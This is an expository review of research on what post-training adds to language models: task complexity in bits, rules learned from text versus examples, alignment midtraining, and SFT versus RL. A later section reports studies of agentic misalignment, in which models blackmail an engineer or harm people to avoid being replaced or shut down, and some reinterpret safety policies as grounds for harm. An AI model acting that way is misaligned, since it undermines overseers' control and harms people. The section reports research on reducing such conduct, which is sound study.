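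The program stores prompts and examples in compressed form, using the model's own predictions. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes almost no space. Adapter weights normally take 16 bits each. The length also includes the Python script, but not the software libraries it calls.

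The count also leaves out the work of finding the program. For an adapter trained on all 395,000 mathematics examples in the study, it includes only the bits needed to store the adapter's weights. A short program therefore shows that the adaptation contains little information, but not that a developer could have found it with little data.

No algorithm can compute C(T_δ | θ) in general, because it is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the uncomputable length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The experiments can give only upper bounds. If a 5,000-bit program reaches the target, the complexity is at most 5,000 bits, but a shorter program may exist. The method can therefore show that a task is easy given a model, but not that it is hard. Estimating C(T_δ) without a model is harder still, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues assume that their tasks are complex instead of measuring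 their complexity.

### Results before and after post-training

Even the shortest programs raised scores substantially. Without adaptation, the study's three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The best programs were mostly prompts at the shortest lengths, training data at middle lengths, and adapter weights at the longest.

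Following exact instructions took more information. IFEval tests whether models obey constraints that software can check, such as writing only in lowercase or using no commas. The models scored best with programs of slightly more than 10⁷ bits, about 1.25 megabytes. This is a tiny fraction of the 23.7 terabytes of text in Olmo 3's pretraining, but thousands of times the length of the mathematics prompt. Although three examples can make a base model sound like an assistant, getting it to follow instructions precisely may require considerably more information.

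To find out what each stage of training contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their search for programs with models at different points in their training. The best GSM8K score they could reach with Olmo3-7B was 1.1% when its weights were random and 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. The random network presumably scored as high as 26.6% because text can follow some of IFEval's instructions, such as avoiding commas, without answering the request.

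The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 2.5 × 10⁷ bits on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits made little difference. Post-training also raised the best scores, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly reduces the added information needed to reach it.

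The size of this drop is uncertain. They note that the post-training data of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of it. They tried two other tasks to separate the effects, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval. Most of the study also uses a pretrained checkpoint from before midtraining, the stage that more than doubled Olmo 3's mathematics average. If the same is true of this comparison, midtraining accounts for some of the drop. Finally, both figures are upper bounds, so a better search might find a much shorter program for the pretrained model and narrow the gap.

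### Gains that continue with more examples

If pretraining supplies the ability, a fine-tuned model's score might be expected to level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it kept rising. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or so examples of one task at a time, and fitted the accuracy P to a power law in the number of examples D:

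P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives an accuracy of about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with the full 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09, compared with 1.06 for instructions with constraints and 1.03 for coding, so returns diminish quickly but do not stop. None of these curves can continue forever, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

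The choice of examples mattered as much as the number. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models for IFEval on either ordinary requests or requests with several constraints each. With 5,000 examples, the fitted curves for Llama 3 8B give an IFEval score of about 46% for the ordinary requests and 64% for the constrained ones. Learning to answer ordinary requests evidently does not fully teach a model to follow detailed constraints.

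The researchers also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the wrong answers of models at several stages of fine-tuning by the kind of mistake. Formatting errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full training set.

One comparison casts doubt on the kind of evaluation used to support the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using the LIMA study's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. Judging that rewards a chatbot's manner can evidently overlook a threefold difference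 in correct answers. The studies by Zhou, Lin and Hewitt and their colleagues all relied largely on such judgments.

Post-training also helped the models use facts that pretraining could not have supplied. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended. Answering one question meant naming the father of the singer whose song had the most Spotify streams in 2023. When the prompt included the relevant event, the base model answered 34% of such questions correctly, and a model fine-tuned on older two-step questions answered 71% correctly. The fine-tuning data contained none of the new facts, so fine-tuning must have improved how the model used them.

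It is less clear whether fine-tuning taught the models a new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues write that the models may have improved their reasoning, which would be acquisition, or learned "to apply it effectively", which would be elicitation. The accuracy figures are not enough to tell which happened without repeated sampling from the base model. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning.

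Much of the conflict with Vergara-Browne and colleagues disappears when both results are measured in bits. Thousands of examples are a lot for a person to write, but they can contain little information for a model that already predicts most of their text. The full set of 395,000 mathematics examples compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, less than four megabytes. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that a few examples do not saturate performance, and they suggest that further improvement may take considerably more information.

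### Where post-training changes the computation

A change could also be superficial because of where it is in the network. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Reasoning is more than superficial by that standard, because retraining only the output layer does not give good scores on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3-7B and obtained programs that were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to restrict the term to knowledge that one linear step can extract.

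In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with the results of *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. If a probe can tell two kinds of text apart, the model represents the difference, even if its answers don't reflect it.

In one task, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI system had written a German text. Probes separated human texts from AI texts well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training lowered sensitivity, a measure on which zero is chance, by 0.34 on average. A drop of that size would take a model from chance, which is 50% of pairs ranked correctly, to about 40%.

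Post-training helped with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including base models whose answers did not reflect the difference. After post-training, the models' answers did reflect it.

To locate the changes, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. If a model with the base model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers still gives the base model's answers, the change must lie in the lower layers. He ran this test on OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the two models that had a suitable checkpoint for every stage. In both, the change in authorship judgments arose during supervised fine-tuning and was in the early layers. The change in how the models handled negated statements was in the middle layers.

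Laubrock considers his results on the representation of the text largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, since post-training mainly altered how the models used that representation. However, the change also reached early layers. The evidence for this comes from two fairly small models and one unusual judgment, on texts that he cannot share. It does not contradict the task-complexity results, because a change in an early layer can still take very few bits to describe.

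The same study shows that fine-tuning can transfer badly to new settings. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on chat messages. A small amount of training had changed how the model used the information it represented.

### Elicitation and the meaning of "superficial"

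Lambert rejects the word "superficial" but keeps much of the idea. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with both and then gain a great deal of speed by improving the aerodynamics. He argues that post-training similarly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour from the base model. His example is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

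He objects that Zhou and colleagues studied style, using evaluations where a few thousand training examples can easily change scores. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can make a base model write out long reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, and he wouldn't call that change superficial. He has the same reservation about later work that obtains mathematical reasoning from roughly 1,000 worked solutions.

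Lambert also qualifies his view by accepting, from Raghavendra and colleagues, that post-training can teach new skills. He says the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining. Eliciting behaviour is currently far more efficient than teaching it, though he expects that this may eventually change. Assuming that a skill came from pretraining is a sensible working rule for developers, but it is difficult to test as a scientific claim, because almost any improvement could count as bringing out a latent skill.

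The participants mean different things by the word:

| Work | A change is superficial if |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | it selects a format for abilities the model already has |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | a few examples are enough for the score to level off |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | a short program produces it, given the weights |
| *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* | retraining the output layer produces it |
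| Laubrock | it affects only the final stages of processing |

A fine-tuning run can meet one of these conditions but not another. For example, training on several thousand word problems is superficial if measured by program length, but not if measured by the number of examples.

Only some of the disagreement is therefore about words. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high the score, before an adaptation counts as superficial. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but because they also use upper bounds, no clear result would refute their version of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues regard the continuing fall in reasoning errors as evidence that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities. Lambert would read many such gains as better use of abilities the model already had. More fine-tuning curves will not settle this, because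 both readings predict that scores rise with data.

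## Rules learned from descriptions and from demonstrations

The fine-tuning examples in the studies of instruction following showed a model the kind of response developers wanted. A developer can also write down a rule and train the model on its text. Pretraining corpora already contain many written rules, in recipes, legal codes and program source code, and a model lowers its loss by predicting their words. But it could predict the wording of a rule perfectly and never follow it, much as a person can recite the offside rule without being able to spot an offside. Experiments with invented rules are the best way to test whether training on a rule's text leads a model to follow it, because the rule cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training data.

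### Source code and solved problems

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, generated 1,000 short Python functions with nonsense names. (Backpropagation, the "backprop" of the title, is the procedure that calculates how each weight should change.) One of the functions is Blaankle:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

The function Blaankle doubles a number and drops any minus sign, so Blaankle of −4 is 8. Nobody could work out the rule from the name, and every model in the study scored zero on such functions before training.

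The training used two losses. The *declarative loss* measures how well the model predicts the text of a rule s, given a context c that points to it:

L_decl(θ) = −log p_θ(s | c)

The *execution loss* measures how well it predicts the result y of applying the rule to an input x:

L_exec(θ) = −log p_θ(y | c, x)

For Blaankle, s is the source code. If x is −4, y is 8, either alone or with the intermediate steps. In the declarative loss, c is a request for the function, so a low loss means the model can recite Blaankle. In the execution loss, c is a word problem that mentions the function without showing its code, so a low loss means the model can use Blaankle.

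In the main experiment, the researchers provided both source code and 30 solved problems for each of 100 functions. For another 100 they provided only the source code, and they tested the model on these. Suppose that Florp, which returns 3x − 1, is in the demonstrated group and Blaankle is in the undemonstrated one. The *proactive* curriculum then goes as follows:

1. The model trains on Florp's source code mixed with solved problems, such as one in which Florp turns 5 into 14. It gets the same material for the other demonstrated functions.
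2. It trains on the source code of Blaankle and the other undemonstrated functions, with no solved problems.
3. In the test, it has to find Blaankle of −4 without the code in its prompt.

The *retroactive* curriculum reverses the order:

1. The model trains on the source code of all the functions, including Florp and Blaankle, with no solved problems.
2. It practises problems about Florp and the other demonstrated functions.
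3. It takes the same test.

Models trained only on the code learned almost nothing about running it. Training only on the first stage of the proactive curriculum also barely improved their answers for the undemonstrated functions. After both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, answered correctly for undemonstrated functions 37% of the time. The answers are integers that a model would rarely guess, so it must often have used code that it had seen only as text to predict.

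Cook and colleagues' explanation is that once a model has learned how the source code of many functions relates to their results, a weight change in training that makes Blaankle's code more probable also tends to make the model better at running Blaankle. They infer this from the scores and did not trace it inside the network.

The models could already run functions of this type when the code was in the prompt, and they did so more reliably than when they had learned the code in training. The first stage therefore only had to teach them to use code stored in their weights, not to understand Python. Lampinen and colleagues found that facts, too, are harder for models to use when learned in training than when given in the prompt.

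Several details of the training made a large difference:

- **Varied contexts.** The researchers wrote 20 templates for the request that precedes a rule and picked one at random for each function. Without this variation the method worked poorly.
- **Code or prose.** GPT-4o rewrote the functions as English descriptions with the same meaning. The models learned better from code, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Prose can be ambiguous, and pretraining may also have given the models more practice at reasoning from code.
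- **Written reasoning.** Models were more accurate when they wrote out the intermediate steps. They sometimes got the answer without doing so, especially the larger ones.
- **Rewards or demonstrations.** In the second stage of the retroactive curriculum, a reward for correct answers activated the undemonstrated functions faster and more robustly than solved examples did. Models trained on the examples first memorised them.

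The method also works for grammars. Cook and colleagues wrote 200 artificial ones, each a short list of formal rules for word order and the placement of adjectives, determiners and adverbs. They gave the model example sentences for half of them and only the rules for the other half. A parser checked the sentences the model wrote in each grammar it had no examples of. After either stage of the proactive curriculum alone, these sentences did about as well as random strings of words. After both stages they did far better, and the model wrote them without reasoning first. Formal notation may matter more than code as such, although the experiment did not compare the grammars with descriptions in prose.

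The benefit was smaller for familiar kinds of programs. The models did well on problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site, before any training. The full proactive curriculum still gave the highest scores, but the retroactive one was no better than training on solved problems alone.

### The value of one rule in examples

In the subtitle of their paper, Cook and colleagues value an instruction at 100 examples. The figure comes from a comparison on the arithmetic functions. After two copies of a model went through the first stage of the proactive curriculum, one trained on the source code of a new function and the other on solved problems for it. The copy trained on source code did at least as well as the other did with up to 100 problems.

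Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage requires extra examples, which neither copy's count includes. In the main experiment, that stage used 3,000 solved problems, 30 for each of 100 functions. If each later rule saves 100 examples, a developer would have to teach about 30 new functions by rule to make up for those 3,000. For one or two functions, writing the examples would take less work. Each rule might save more than 100 examples if the first stage also helped the second copy learn from solved problems, since a model without that preparation might have needed more of them.

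A rule can also cover cases that examples leave out. The Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Web pages contain many messages with a shift of 13 and few with most other shifts, so a model trained on them gets uneven practice. To reproduce this problem, Cook and colleagues invented three ciphers based on well-known ones and wrote demonstrations that favoured certain shifts. After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, GPT-4o did worse on shifts that were rare in them.

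Another copy of GPT-4o first learned from LeetCode problems how source code relates to results, then trained on the ciphers' source code. Its accuracy depended much less on the shift, because the code treats the shift as a variable and works the same way for every value. Both copies were still better at very small and very large shifts, which move a letter only a short way around the alphabet. Training on the code and the skewed demonstrations together gave the best results. The demonstrations helped the model apply the rule more reliably, and the code corrected their bias.

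### Procedures in pretraining text

Pretraining mixes rules and examples together. To see whether the order matters, Cook and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single mixture of all their training material. With few copies of the undemonstrated functions' source code, this worked less well than training in two stages. As they added copies, each preceded by a different request, the result approached that of the proactive curriculum. They suspect that the model learns little from the code it sees early on, because it hasn't yet learned how code relates to results. A pretraining corpus that repeats a procedure in many places, alongside solved problems of the same general kind, might therefore teach a model to use the procedure.

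Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the pretraining data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked which documents had made a model more likely to give a particular answer. The direct method is to remove one document, train the model again and compare the two models, but repeating this for millions of documents would take too much computation. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining.

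Suppose that training finds the weights θ* that minimise the total loss J(θ), and that one document d then gets a little extra weight ε. The best weights become

θ*(ε) = argmin_θ [ J(θ) + ε · L(d, θ) ]

where L(d, θ) is the loss on that document. For a very small ε, the weights move at the rate

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ*)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights towards predicting the document better. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that records how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Its inverse allows large movements where the loss is flat and only small ones where other documents hold the weights in place. If f is the log-probability of the model's answer, the influence of d on that answer is

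I_f(d) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ*)

A document has a high score if learning from it changes the weights in a way that makes the answer more probable, and a negative score if it makes the answer less probable.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it by treating the layers as independent and leaving out the attention weights. Even then, ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 80 questions per model. As a check, they ranked fine-tuning documents the same way, removed the most influential ones and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

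Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others required a short calculation with written steps: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or a linear equation. If a model retrieves an answer, a few documents containing that answer should strongly influence its output. If it applies a general procedure, the same documents should influence its output on many questions of one type, whatever the numbers.

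The facts fitted the first pattern and the calculations mostly fitted the second. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a calculation, even when the answer appeared elsewhere in the sample. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one calculation strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type. Individual documents also mattered less for calculations than for facts. For most of the slope questions, the top hundred or so documents included a method for finding a slope, in code or mathematical notation. Code was overrepresented among both the documents that helped most and those that hurt most.

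This is good evidence that the models did not simply look up their sums. It is weaker evidence that they learned from rules rather than examples, because the influential documents included both general descriptions of a procedure and applications of it to other numbers. The models also already solved these tasks at least 80% of the time, and the study found shared procedures only within a task. To separate the effects of description and demonstration, an experimenter has to control which of them the training text contains.

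### A charter with undemonstrated clauses

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with rules of conduct. Developers cannot demonstrate good conduct in every situation a model will meet, so some add documents about the principles they want it to follow, in a midtraining stage before the usual fine-tuning. They hope the model will apply those principles where it has had no demonstrations.

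The experiment takes place in an invented world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A document called the Qalvori Charter determines which crew gets each voyage. A crew must first pass three tests to qualify. The clerk then compares the qualified crews on four measures in a fixed order, moving to the next only to break a tie. The Charter never mentions cost, so the researchers could set prices that made the right crew under the Charter either the cheapest or a more expensive one.

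| Clause | Decides cases in the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Skill at least equal to the voyage's difficulty | yes |
| Fewer than three voyages this week | no |
| Any specialty that the voyage requires | yes |
| Fewer voyages this year | yes |
| More days since the last voyage | yes |
| More deferrals this quarter | no |
| Lower registry rank | yes |

All seven clauses appeared in the Charter documents, which were written as memos, blog posts and other ordinary text. These documents made up half of the midtraining tokens, and general text made up the rest. The models then learned to follow instructions in general, and finally trained on 8,192 assignments in which the correct answer followed the Charter and was not the cheapest crew. Five clauses were enough to answer all of these correctly, so the two held-out clauses were never needed. A control model had the same training, except that unrelated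 text replaced the Charter documents.

The demonstrations were enough to teach both models the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so any benefit from the documents could appear only on the held-out clauses. In cases decided by a held-out clause, GLM-4.5-Air chose the right crew 53% of the time after Charter midtraining, compared with 19% for its control. Google's Gemma 3 27B did so 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control.

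However, about half of the documents worked through a particular case instead of only describing the rules. In one memo, four crews had each made 14 voyages that year, with 18 days since the last, and the assignment went to the crew with four deferrals, ahead of those with three, two and one. Baines and colleagues suspected that such cases accounted for much of the effect, so they replaced the documents that worked through the two held-out clauses with the same number of tokens of documents that only discussed those clauses.

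The benefit of midtraining was then, in their words, "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. The paper does not define the factor. It could be the share of the benefit that disappeared or the share that remained, and the two readings give quite different scores:

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 26% |
| Charter documents with worked cases | 53% | 37% |
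| Descriptions only, if the factor is the share lost | about 28% | about 33% |
| Descriptions only, if the factor is the share kept | about 44% | about 30% |

The wording and the paper's conclusion both suggest that the figure is the share of the benefit lost, not the share kept. Baines and colleagues write that a model learns such rules robustly only if some training data demonstrates them, which would be an odd summary if GLM had kept almost three quarters of the benefit. On either reading, descriptions helped less than worked cases but still had a small positive effect. With one training run per condition, a gain of a few points could be due to chance.

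In a related experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the researchers removed the worked cases for all seven clauses. The demonstrations were ambiguous because the Charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew, and the researchers tested the models on cases where the two differed. The control model followed the Charter in 22% of these cases. Midtraining on the usual documents raised this to 65%, but midtraining on descriptions alone raised it only to 37%.

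Even the descriptions included some concrete cases. A sample memo about the deferral rule mentions in passing that a crew with three deferrals should be chosen ahead of a crew with one. A corpus with no cases at all might have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Baines and colleagues also used the ambiguous demonstrations to test whether documents can supply the reason behind a choice. They midtrained some models on the Charter and others on documents about clerks who always maximise profit. They then trained all the models on the same assignments, which fitted both principles. When the principles later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 90% of the time after Charter midtraining, 5% after profit midtraining and 37% after neither. Documents can thus strongly affect how a model interprets demonstrations that fit more than one principle.

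The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the cheapest crew won against the Charter, the Charter-trained model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The other 98% of the demonstrations fitted both principles equally well, so only these 164 cases favoured either one, which makes the result less surprising than the small proportion suggests. The researchers claim in the abstract that such examples erase the effect of midtraining, but this is too strong for the opposite case. After 164 demonstrations in favour of the Charter, the profit-trained GLM model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control.

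The conflicting demonstrations changed how the Charter-trained model behaved. With or without them, it scored about the same on a quiz about the clauses and was equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit, so a developer who tested it only with questions would have missed the change.

Naming the Charter in a midtrained Gemma model's prompt as a reminder brought no significant improvement, but including the full list of rules did. Cook and colleagues' models were also more reliable when the prompt included the rule.

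Reward training did not help here as it had with the arithmetic functions. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model on the ambiguous assignments with rewards instead of demonstrations. When the model answered without reasoning first, Charter midtraining made a difference of only 8 percentage points. When it reasoned, it sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter documents and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Reward training probably helped less here because the model could earn the full reward by comparing prices, whereas in the arithmetic task a model earned a positive reward only for the correct result of a function, so it had to run the code.

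Training a model on demonstrations of some rules can make it follow others less often. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and midtrained models on documents about it. Its rules include ending every line with two semicolons and putting underscores between the groups of digits in a large number. Before any demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air used a set of four such rules in 74.6% of the test problems written for them, while the control model used them in 0.4%. Many of the documents contained code, so that score is not due to description alone. The model then trained on 1,024 examples, nine tenths of them Python 4 programs that used four other rules. It became better at those rules, but its use of the first four, which were not demonstrated, fell to 49.6%. For a smaller Gemma model, it fell from 47.7% to 9.2%.

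The Charter results look less favourable to written rules than those of Cook and colleagues, whose models ran functions they had never seen demonstrated. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Cook and colleagues first trained their models on a hundred pairs of a rule and its applications, whereas the clerk had only five demonstrated clauses from which to learn how the Charter's text relates to decisions. Their rules were also written as source code, which is more exact than a memo. Finally, each arithmetic problem indicated which function it required, while the clerk had to recognise that the Charter applied at all, even though there was an obvious alternative. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time.

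### Laboratory reports on teaching principles

AI developers have tried the same approach on conduct that matters more to them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response to agentic misalignment, in which models from several developers took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A shorter version on Anthropic's website, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes much of the problem to a gap in the training of Claude 4. Almost all of its alignment training consisted of chat conversations, and none of the chat data had the model use tools on its own. When Anthropic repeated that kind of training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

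Anthropic then trained models on documents about its constitution, the text that sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. In a passage reprinted by MarketNews, the company gives three reasons for expecting this to work: the documents extend earlier training on ethical reasoning, they make the intended character clear enough that fine-tuning on part of it should bring out the whole, and they improve the model's general picture of how AI systems behave. Together with fictional stories about a well-behaved AI, the documents cut agentic misalignment by more than a factor of three, although neither the documents nor the stories were related to the test scenarios. This combined figure does not show how much the documents contributed on their own.

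*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, provides the strongest evidence of transfer. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In a simple demonstration, the researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained one copy of a Llama model on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothing, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

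They then wrote a spec on how a model should regard its own replacement. In it they explained, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They midtrained models on documents about this spec, then trained them on single-turn conversations that demonstrated it. In the test, a model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm.

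| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no spec documents | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The percentages are average rates of misconduct over four training runs. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result of using both. The documents also reduced the number of conversations required, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5-32B. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct even without the documents, so the test was too easy at that point to show whether they still helped.

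Baines and colleagues reproduced parts of this work and confirmed that the published models had low rates of misconduct. They also added conversations that contradicted the spec to the training data. When these made up 2% of the data, the misconduct rate of the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for the model without spec midtraining. At 20%, the midtrained model's rate was the same as the starting model's. Midtraining therefore gave substantial protection against a few bad examples, more than in the Charter experiment, but not against many.

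The cheese result held up less well. If documents change how a model generalises from fine-tuning, the two stages together should do more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues measured this with the expression

T(docs, cheese) − T(no docs, cheese) − T(docs, no cheese) + T(no docs, no cheese)

where T is the strength of the value in question, and "cheese" refers to the conversations. A positive result means that the combination added something. They tried six models and both values, twelve combinations in all. Six gave clearly positive results, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. In several cases the documents had shifted a model's values before it saw any conversation about cheese. This was only an approximate replication, with one training run per condition, so it does not overturn the original finding for the Llama model. It does make it doubtful that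 the effect is dependable across models.

OpenAI obtained a largely negative result with different documents. *Alignment pretraining* (2026) had reported that models with 6.9 billion weights behaved better after training on positive synthetic text about AI systems. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers midtrained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on some of that project's synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens. The documents were fictional stories in which an AI chose between good and bad conduct. One version of the model trained on stories in which the AI chose well, and another on stories in which it chose badly.

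After further training on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two versions still differed on questions close to the stories. They scored about the same on most of the chat tests. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither version differed significantly from a model trained without the stories. The version trained on bad conduct did better on one benchmark of concern for human well-being.

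These documents described the fictional AI's behaviour and its reasons, but they did not explain a spec that the model itself was meant to follow. OpenAI also did no safety training after midtraining, to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues had found that documents need demonstrations of the same principles to work well, so the two results are compatible. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports intermediate results. Demonstrations improved conduct on all of its alignment tests, while midtraining on documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the demonstrations.

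The two studies also held out different things, which makes the success of Li and colleagues easier to reconcile with the Charter experiment. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on conversations that demonstrated the spec's principles, then tested it in a new setting, with tools and a long series of emails. Baines and colleagues kept the setting the same and held out two of the rules. Documents may well help a model apply a demonstrated principle in new circumstances while doing much less for a rule that no example has illustrated.

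The explanations in the documents also seem to matter. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies as grounds for harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. Both additions also lowered the overall rate of misconduct, so part of the improvement came from giving more detail, whether or not it explained the rules' purpose.

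## Demonstrations and rewards compared on the same task

In the experiments on written rules, reward training sometimes worked better than demonstrations and sometimes barely helped, but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used each method to train the same starting model on the same tasks, then changed the rules or the images in the test. Their title became a common summary of how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) differ, but several later papers dispute it.

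### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of these face cards. Each prompt includes the rule for counting them.

Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. The ace counts as 1.

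| Answer | If the king is 10 | If the king is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 | correct | wrong, since no card is worth 10 |
| (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 | wrong, since no card is worth 13 | correct |

A model that had memorised the training rule would give the first answer in both cases. A model that had understood the new rule could still fail in a different way, as in one sample answer from the paper, (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which gives the king its new value but comes to 34. A low score under the new rule therefore does not by itself show memorisation.

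The navigation task uses street views of real cities. The model follows written directions and chooses an action at each point. In training it names turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the changed test it has to use relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned a Llama model with 11 billion weights on demonstrations, then continued training it with either more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). During RL, a program checked each answer and added the result to the prompt, and the model could try again. In the card game, it had up to five attempts. The SFT examples showed only a correct first answer.

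The two methods got equal computation. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating D tokens takes about 2ND. RL requires both, and the researchers estimated that in the card game it generated six tokens for every token it trained on. Each RL training token therefore took about 6N + 2N × 6 = 18N operations, compared with 6N for SFT. This let SFT train on about three times as many tokens after the shared start, so a lack of training does not explain its worse result.

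| Change in the test | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards in images, red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, nine cities instead of New York alone | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

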